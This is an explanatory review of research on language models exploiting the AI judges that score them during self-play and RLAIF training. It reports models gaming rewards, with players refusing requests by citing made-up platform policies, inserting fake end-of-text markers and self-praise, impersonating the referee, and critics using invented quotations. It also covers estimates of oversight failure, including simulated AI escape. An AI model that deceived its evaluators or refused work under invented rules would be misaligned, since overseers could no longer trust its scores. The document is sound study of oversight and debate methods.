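The headline setting was artificial because the player's reasoning mode was switched off and it was told to return only a final answer and a trace of its working. This kept accuracy near 20%, although the same 4-billion-parameter model solves about 93% of such problems when it can reason first. At 93% accuracy, the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed 7 percentage points, whatever the referee accepts. The referee also did better when it had to commit to its own answer first, accepting almost no wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when most answers are wrong, and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a strong model doing easy arithmetic.

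A test on programming problems removed the handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, with full reasoning, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and the same model chose the one it judged best. Hidden tests then measured the true success rate. For a single program, the model's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points. For the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the true rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The test involved no training, so the result can't be due to a peculiarity of DPO.

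An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 choosing from the same programs had a gap of 0.38. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was −0.11 when the instructions told the model to be strict and +0.72 when they were more lenient, although the programs and their test results were identical.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, returned to GSM8K but let the players write out their solutions, and trained them with GRPO against frozen referees. When a 1.5-billion-parameter player trained against a referee of the same size, its acceptance rate rose from 0.78 to 0.99 while its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. The gap between the two grew from 0.17 to 0.56, though it could not have exceeded 0.39 if accuracy had stayed at 0.61. Good starting accuracy therefore offers limited protection, because training can lower accuracy and make a larger gap possible.

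With a 7-billion-parameter referee, the same player's accuracy ended where it began, but the referee's acceptance rate rose from 0.66 to 0.78. In one accepted answer, which doesn't look like cheating, the player correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter player's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. This showed that the player could improve with training, which the earlier control had left open, but the referees' rewards produced no detectable improvement. A 0.5-billion-parameter player made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

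These runs also showed a misleading sign of progress. The answers that players sampled during training became more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of player and referee. In the four of those 11 that Wang checked, this was mostly because the players had become less random. They more often sampled the answers that were already most probable, and those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

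A player can win approval without improving even when the referee is just a majority vote over the player's own answers. The player answers a question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

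Players don't always exploit the referee. When Gemma-3-12B took both roles in the GSM8K self-play loop, with an accuracy of about 0.24, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs. The other two runs differed only in random seed and showed no inflation. In the three inflated runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and far more answers reached the length limit. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a referee can be trusted.

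### Reward over-optimisation before self-play

Researchers had measured a similar effect, called reward over-optimisation, in training from human feedback. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of expensive human labels and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised players against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell.

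With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the true quality well:

- best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how strongly the referee's errors reduce it. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-N peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 drafts. By d = 4 the whole improvement is gone. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. A larger player reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

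Noise explains why true quality improves less than the score. If half the variation in scores is independent noise, in the simplest model only half of any increase in score is real. But this kind of noise doesn't make true quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to players moving towards texts unlike those the referee learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the referee may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

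Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the referee and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, more optimisation no longer helps. More labels help only slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by roughly 40%. Their experiments fitted this pattern well, but again a large reward model defined true quality.

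The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

In these curves from the older work, the reward helps at first and harms later. Wang points out that the GSM8K players instead exploited their referees' errors from the start, with no clear period of improvement. A new self-play loop could behave either way, so an early gain does not guarantee that players will keep improving, and the lack of one is already a warning.

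Human judges have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training from human feedback raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely changed how many were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Replacing the learned referee with people would therefore not remove the problem, at least when the work is hard to check.

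### What counts as a wrong answer in an essay

A GSM8K answer is either right or wrong, but an essay on charging drivers can have an invented statistic in one paragraph and an excellent argument in the next. The bound on the gap still holds if someone sets a threshold for acceptable essays and *a* is the share that meets it. If 90% of the essays meet the threshold, the gap can't exceed 0.1. If a stricter threshold passes only 10%, the gap can reach 0.9. Tasks where good work is rare therefore allow the largest gap, and persuasive writing may well be one of them.

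One approach is to look for the referee's errors criterion by criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions while another model marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the marks. When GPT-4o-mini refereed the medical questions, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end.

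The false positives fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the referee credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A person marking an essay could easily make any of these mistakes.

A more accurate referee, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer such errors, but the flaws in the rubric remained. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.85 lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower.

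About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this link is a correlation, and the checkers are models too. The imbalance in the rubrics is still a plausible explanation, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

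Sometimes players do get better at winning people over, but they do it in a problematic way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between two versions, and the player learned from the version that the majority preferred. The trained Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of the simulated contests. Human readers preferred them at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain was not limited to the simulated audience.

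At the same time, the share of these pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Across both models and five kinds of harmful content, the rate rose in nine of ten cases. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in the sales pitches is too rare to explain much of the extra approval. But a referee that only reports which pitch it prefers cannot subtract points for false ones, and whether a player that wins more approval while misrepresenting more has improved depends on whether q includes honesty.

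Recorded conversations offer a different check because they show what a person really said next. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of everyday conversations. The referee, the same model, saw the real reply and gave the player's line up to 2 points in total, based on how close it was in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it included. The score rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the player could reason before replying.

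Meanwhile, the players became worse at predicting the real replies. The average log-probability they gave those replies, where closer to zero is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Two people also compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model's lines won 36.5% of the time, while those from the players trained against the referee never won. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human replies reached 47.25%, so the task was learnable.

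The players raised their scores by writing very long replies, repeating details or whole lines from the conversation, and asking needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses, presumably because one of them might match. Gandhi and colleagues stopped some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but this led to new exploits. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used as the training referee because of its cost and rate limits.

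## Choosing a referee strong enough for the players

The dialogue experiment suggests that a stronger referee is harder to trick, but strength can mean several things. Suppose a player submits an essay on charging drivers to enter the city centre. The referee may be unable to tell a good essay from a better one. It may miss an invented traffic figure. Or it may detect that the essay never answers the question, but approve it anyway because the player insists that the question was improper. A referee can have any of these weaknesses without the others, and they affect training differently, so designers should test for each one before training starts.

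### Tests on labelled pairs

A referee that can't tell good from better gives the same score to everything above a certain standard. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, because the rewards don't differ. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had a large open-source model rate 100 short stories by five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open-source model gave every story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities. Human readers' creativity ratings for the same stories varied, with an average of 3.27.

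One workaround is to use the referee's probabilities instead of its final score, so that a referee that assigns 90% probability to a 5 and 10% to a 4 awards 4.9. But GRPO amplifies even tiny differences between scores, so this may only replace a flat reward with a noisy one.

One can test for this gap by showing the referee pairs of good and better texts in both orders and counting ties, contradictions and wrong verdicts. If the referee independently picks the text it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions in 55.4% of pairs across judges from four open-weight model families, and in 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge. Noise of this kind can't explain rates above 50%. A judge that picks whichever text comes first about 88% of the time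 would be expected to contradict itself at Gemma's rate.

When a referee overlooks errors, the reward rises instead of staying flat, as in the GSM8K experiments. Designers can test for this by planting a single error in a copy of a sound text. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) made training pairs in a similar way, by having a model rewrite human-written stories with instructions to damage only one aspect, such as the ending. The same method could produce an essay with one altered figure or one missing step in the argument. Designers should measure the false-positive rate for each type of error, since the average can be misleading.

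Asking the referee to identify the error also helps, because a pair has only two possible verdicts and a referee can choose the right one by luck. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons a 12-billion-parameter referee gave for its correct verdicts with human reviewers' reasons. About 26% of the correct verdicts had unreliable reasons when training rewarded only the verdict, and 17% when it also rewarded sound reasons.

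To test for the third gap, one can take bad texts that the referee correctly rejects and add material that argues for a better verdict without improving the text, such as self-praise or an invented rule. The share of verdicts that change shows how easily a player could overturn a correct verdict this way. In training, this gap may stay hidden until a player finds an argument that works, after which the reward can jump. When the task is persuasive writing, the player is supposed to persuade the reader, so the added material should be about the verdict rather than the topic.

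A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a referee's accuracy. If a referee scores 73% on 100 pairs, its true accuracy could be between about 64% and 82%.

### Matching people's choices between stories

Several researchers have measured how well referees predict which story people will prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also discarded pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

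Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70% and Llama-3.1-8B on 58%. The best small reward models, which Fein and colleagues trained on another 43,827 pairs, reached 78%. A model they trained to write out its reasoning before the verdict reached only 72%.

People wrote all of these stories, whereas a self-play referee has to compare texts by the same model. Fein and colleagues ran a test closer to self-play. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Human readers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. So a reward model that did fairly well on human stories agreed only weakly with readers on model-written ones, even when the choice was between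 its best and worst of 64.

If the referee's mistakes are random, they mostly slow training down. At 78% accuracy, 100 comparisons contain 56 more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If 57% of verdicts are correct and 41% are wrong, the difference is only 16, so training would need roughly twelve times as many comparisons for an equally reliable signal. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the referee always prefers tidy endings, the player only learns to write tidier endings as comparisons are added.

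Newer measurements are not clearly better. Xia and colleagues had models choose the best of four stories, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing model, at 66.3%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model they trained on about 100,000 story pairs scored 75.0%. Several general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing, and another, from the generation before the Skywork model in Language Self-Play, scored 31.0%. They also found that existing reward models tend to favour model-written stories over human ones. Language models proposed many of the benchmark's rankings before people checked them, which may have helped the language-model judges.

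In October 2026, Li and colleagues measured accuracies between 57% and 70% for six open-weight reward models on the LitBench pairs. Their own best referee reached 69.6%, below the specialised models of 2025. These tests don't cover the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, which may well do better. But general ability may not help much in judging creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models averaged 53.9% on pairs of creative texts, and that their reasoning ability had almost no relation to their accuracy. The best specialised reward model reached 81.8%.

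Disagreement among people limits how high such figures can go. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash's ratings of stories had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human annotators, while a single annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. Agreement is much higher on plainer questions, such as a story's genre and whether it follows the prompt. On a set of such questions, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between judge and humans, and 91.6% between humans. A referee may therefore be good enough to check whether a story follows its prompt long before it can choose the better of two stories that do.

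*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns, based on tests on descriptions of computer code, that pooling the labels of people who disagree can make a referee appear to match or surpass humans. It is safer to report the referee's accuracy separately for pairs on which people agree.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning referees in training

Even a referee that does well on labelled examples can fail in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a broad mixture of chatbot instructions. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated a strong model's scores as the true measure of quality. This "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, and it scored responses from 0 to 9.

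Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller referees, all Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning referees had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output a score directly. The reasoning referees had at most 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with GRPO, receiving more reward the closer their scores were to the judge's.

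Liu and colleagues then froze the referees and used them, in solo judging, to train players that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The players trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, writing eight responses to each instruction. During training, the gold-standard judge scored the players' responses to 1,000 held-out instructions.

Most players trained against a non-reasoning referee eventually earned the full 9 points from it, while their gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. Larger referees delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter one didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

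The gold-standard score also kept rising with the reasoning referees of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning referee, the score eventually declined, though less than with a non-reasoning referee of the same size.

The referees' agreement with the gold-standard judge before training did not predict these results. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

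| Referee | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Players' final gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 0.90 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.86 | high |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.89 | high |

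Two referees with the same agreement had opposite results, and the referee with the highest agreement led to a low score. The labelled responses came from ordinary models, so they probably contained few of the odd responses that players discover after hundreds of training steps.

Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter referee that reasoned for about 40, 200 and 980 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 to 0.89, and the players trained against the longest-reasoning version had the highest average gold-standard scores.

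But those high scores did not mean the responses were good. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama player trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning referee and found the same strategy in all of them. The player refused the request, citing a made-up platform policy that forbade it. It also inserted text suggesting that the response had ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal. For example, when a user requested at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the player wrote no essay, but the gold-standard judge treated the invented policy as real and awarded 9 points.

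The judge's instructions already warned about responses designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy even worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama player scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the other prompts, which include difficult programming and mathematics questions, it scored 39.1%.

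Another Llama player scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other prompts. Its referee was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that compared responses in pairs. The player's responses contained fake end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise and extra requirements that they then satisfied. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark the other response down for missing them. The players that started from the two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark than the first Llama player.

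The reasoning referees still led players to exploits, and these also worked on the outside judges. The successful referees had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and may have inherited its blind spots, which would explain why the same exploits worked on both. The rise in the gold-standard score was a judge-relative gain, since anyone who read the responses could see that the essay was missing. This evidence applies more directly to persuasive and creative writing than the GSM8K results do, because the tasks were open-ended and the exploit worked on creative prompts.

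Reasoning helped here but lowered accuracy on LitBench. The results are compatible because here the referee had to predict the scores of another model that reasons, while on LitBench it had to predict readers' taste.

### How far ahead the players can be

Irving and colleagues expected that a referee could be less capable than the players. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a weaker model's chance of successfully supervising a stronger one depends on the gap in ability between them. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

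Engels and colleagues ran a debate game in which two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge without access to any source article chose between them. They took 20 questions from each of four datasets with known answers. They tried 13 models as debaters and judges, from Llama-3.2-3B to ChatGPT-4o, and fitted separate ratings for skill at judging and skill at misleading the judge.

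On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, and on the fourth, general ability made little difference to either skill. This suggests that the referee's ability matters more than how far the players surpass it. However, the debaters only followed prompts and had not been trained against the judge. After such training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama could deceive both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

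Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape of an AI | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than chance, even though debate looks by far the safest of the games. A judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games.

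These figures are extrapolations rather than measured failure rates, because they are for a gap of 400 points and the models differed by at most 274. They also allow for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every link does, so two links that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. The estimates use whichever number of links works best, which makes them fairly favorable to the supervisor.

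The gap between players and referee can widen during self-play because the players improve while a fixed referee does not. A referee that was good enough at first may later become unable to rank their work, so it makes sense to repeat the tests during training with the players' latest texts. Debate researchers can also deliberately weaken the referee to study this problem before players outgrow the best one available.

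### A referee from the players' own family

In many self-play loops, the referee comes from the same model family as the players. In *SCOPE*, the referee is a frozen copy of the original player. Such a referee may favour its own family's style.

This bias is easy to mismeasure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers for their quality. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers from those families to 194 prompts. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. Qwen's answers were also the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, so quality may account for some of this difference.

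Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from having their own judge. The average gain was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Human preferences, where two annotators agreed, did not account for the effect.

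The judges may favour familiar text. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and the family effect shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this. They caution that this is a correlation.

In solo judging, the family bonus may do less harm than it seems, because GRPO cancels any bonus that all of a player's drafts share. It would be more worrying if the referee gave the highest score to whichever draft it found most predictable, because training would then make the player's writing increasingly typical of its family. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested tended to rate more predictable stories higher, even for surprise and originality. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly shifts its ratings toward predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

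The bonus matters more when players from different families compete, or when the same referee compares a trained player with an outside model. Hiding the model names helps little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and removing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

The size of the bias also varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong sign of it among frontier models.

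A referee from another family removes the family bonus, but not the errors that families share, such as those the Qwen player exploited on GSM8K. An outside referee is the better choice if it does equally well on the labelled pairs. If it does clearly worse, the favouritism is probably the smaller problem, because it amounts to a few points and mostly cancels within a group.

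## Adding an opponent who argues before the referee

Designers who can't find a stronger referee can give the one they have more information. In debate training, one player (the author) writes something, and another (the critic) argues against it before the referee decides. The author receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and the critic receives 1 − r, so the critic gains whatever the author loses.

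Suppose the essay on charging drivers contains a made-up traffic figure. A weak referee working alone may miss it. A critic gets a higher reward for pointing it out, and the referee then has to check one figure instead of searching the whole essay for mistakes. But the critic gets the same reward for persuading the referee to reject a sound essay. Like the 2018 proposal, the method depends on real flaws being easier to argue convincingly than invented ones.

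Suppose, as a made-up example, that a referee alone accepts 95% of good essays and 70% of bad ones, a discrimination of 0.25. With a critic, it accepts 85% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, a discrimination of 0.55. Some good essays lose their reward, but by this measure the referee separates good essays from bad more than twice as well.

### Early debate training with assigned answers

Anthropic tried training models to debate in 2023, but this did not make the referee significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Two copies of Llama-3-8B debated a question about a short story, one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The referee, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the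 debaters quoted.

At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's reward was the referee's average confidence in that debater's answer at the end. A variant of DPO then trained the model towards the version with the higher reward.

After this training, the referee picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a single player to defend an assigned answer with no opponent (consultancy) did not produce this gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the training referee also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked on the training referee specifically.

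Most of debate's advantage came from the referee seeing arguments for both answers, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. The referee was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read independently written speeches for both answers, and 77% with full debate. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so the players couldn't learn to give better ones. The referee also couldn't see the story, which made it unusually dependent on what the players chose to reveal.

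### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the author choose its own answer and showed the referee everything except the players' private reasoning. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts.) A round has four steps:

1. The author receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
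2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The referee reads all of this and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
4. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the author, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both author and critic with different prompts, so what it learns as critic also changes the weights it uses as author. The referee is a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about 66% of the problems itself. The player starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it.

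For each problem, the training algorithm picks either the solution or the critique to improve. If it picks the critique, it generates one solution, then several critiques of it, and gets a verdict on each. Differences in reward reflect the critiques, because the problem and solution are the same. About half of each batch trains the author and half the critic.

Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for exceeding it grew with the excess. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with solo judging by the same referee and with training on the true answers. For debate and solo judging, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

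### Measuring the referee with the Matthews correlation coefficient

To see whether players were exploiting the referee, Kenton and colleagues tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers that the referee accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

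The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the referee accepts 65 of these and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The numerator is 65 · 15 − 15 · 5 = 900, the denominator is about 1,833, and the MCC is 0.49. If the players then learn to get all 70 correct answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones accepted, the MCC drops to 0.27. The share of right verdicts falls only from 80% to 73%, because most answers are correct and a referee that accepts nearly everything is usually right.

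The MCC and discrimination both account for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so both fall when a critic persuades the referee to reject good work. The MCC also depends on what share of the answers are correct, while discrimination does not.

### What the critic changed

When the referee judged alone, its MCC fell while the reward kept rising, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

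| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solo judging | 0.726 |
| Debate | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

To put the improvement in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divided it by the most that a perfect reward could be expected to add:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%.

Recovering 45% of the gap amounts to an improvement of only about two percentage points. The 45% also depends heavily on the figure for true answers, which comes from a single run. If that figure were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The solo figure pools three runs and the debate figure four, with different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem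 as independent.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the peak accuracy because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when solo judging has peaked. A method that stays near its best is therefore much easier to use.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the author. A solo run at the same low rate would help separate this from the critic's effect. But the two setups also produced different kinds of solutions. Under solo judging, the author learned to insert remarks impersonating the referee or an imaginary critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained some. With a real critic, it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to insert such remarks.

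One published debate shows a critique working as intended. The author had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that at this bound the author's equation has only one real solution, but the problem requires three. The referee worked through the algebra, agreed, and ruled against the author. In another debate, the critic raised a confused objection to a correct solution, and the referee checked the objection and dismissed it.

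### Critics that exploit the referee

The critic was usually prompted to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything and often picked at ambiguities in the problem's wording. Prompting it to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour, because the reward was the same.

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post about the experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the referee by default unless something restrains them.

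Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind a dishonest critic, because after training they keep only the author's first answer. The critic has done its job if that answer has improved. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of the truth. But limiting the critic so that it can't overwhelm the referee can also prevent it from explaining a subtle mistake.

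To test whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained it separately with the true answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen referee of the truth, it improved only slowly. The referee's votes may have been too hard to change, or too noisy, for honest argument to be rewarded reliably.

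A concurrent 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less restrained critic. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played author and critic, and Llama-3.1-8B was the referee. The author proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic responded, the author replied, and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to attack nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by agreeing that the solution looked right, then declared it incorrect in its last turn, when the author could no longer reply. The referee rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

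The author's solutions still improved, and their final accuracy fell between that of solo judging and that of training on true answers. This ranking is tentative because there was only one random seed and more work went into the debate prompts than the solo ones. When the referee was as strong as the players, the arrangements no longer clearly differed in accuracy, and the spurious attacks took hold more slowly.

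An author can improve even while the referee's verdicts get worse. In the earlier example, a very harsh critic might lead the referee to accept only 40% of good essays and 10% of bad ones. If 80% of the essays are good, the share of correct verdicts falls from 82% without a critic to 50% with one. But discrimination rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30, so good work still has an advantage. With GRPO and similar methods, a critic that lowers every score by the same amount does little harm unless the referee ends up rejecting everything.

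### A weaker referee and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their referee by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. When this referee judged alone, the author exploited it very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the author rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard referee with a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the standard referee, presumably because the critic had already kept its verdicts stable.

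It is less clear that the weak referee received better arguments. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. The author's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Still, the referee's short explanations focused more on the mathematics after the rebuttal, perhaps because two conflicting claims gave it something specific to check.

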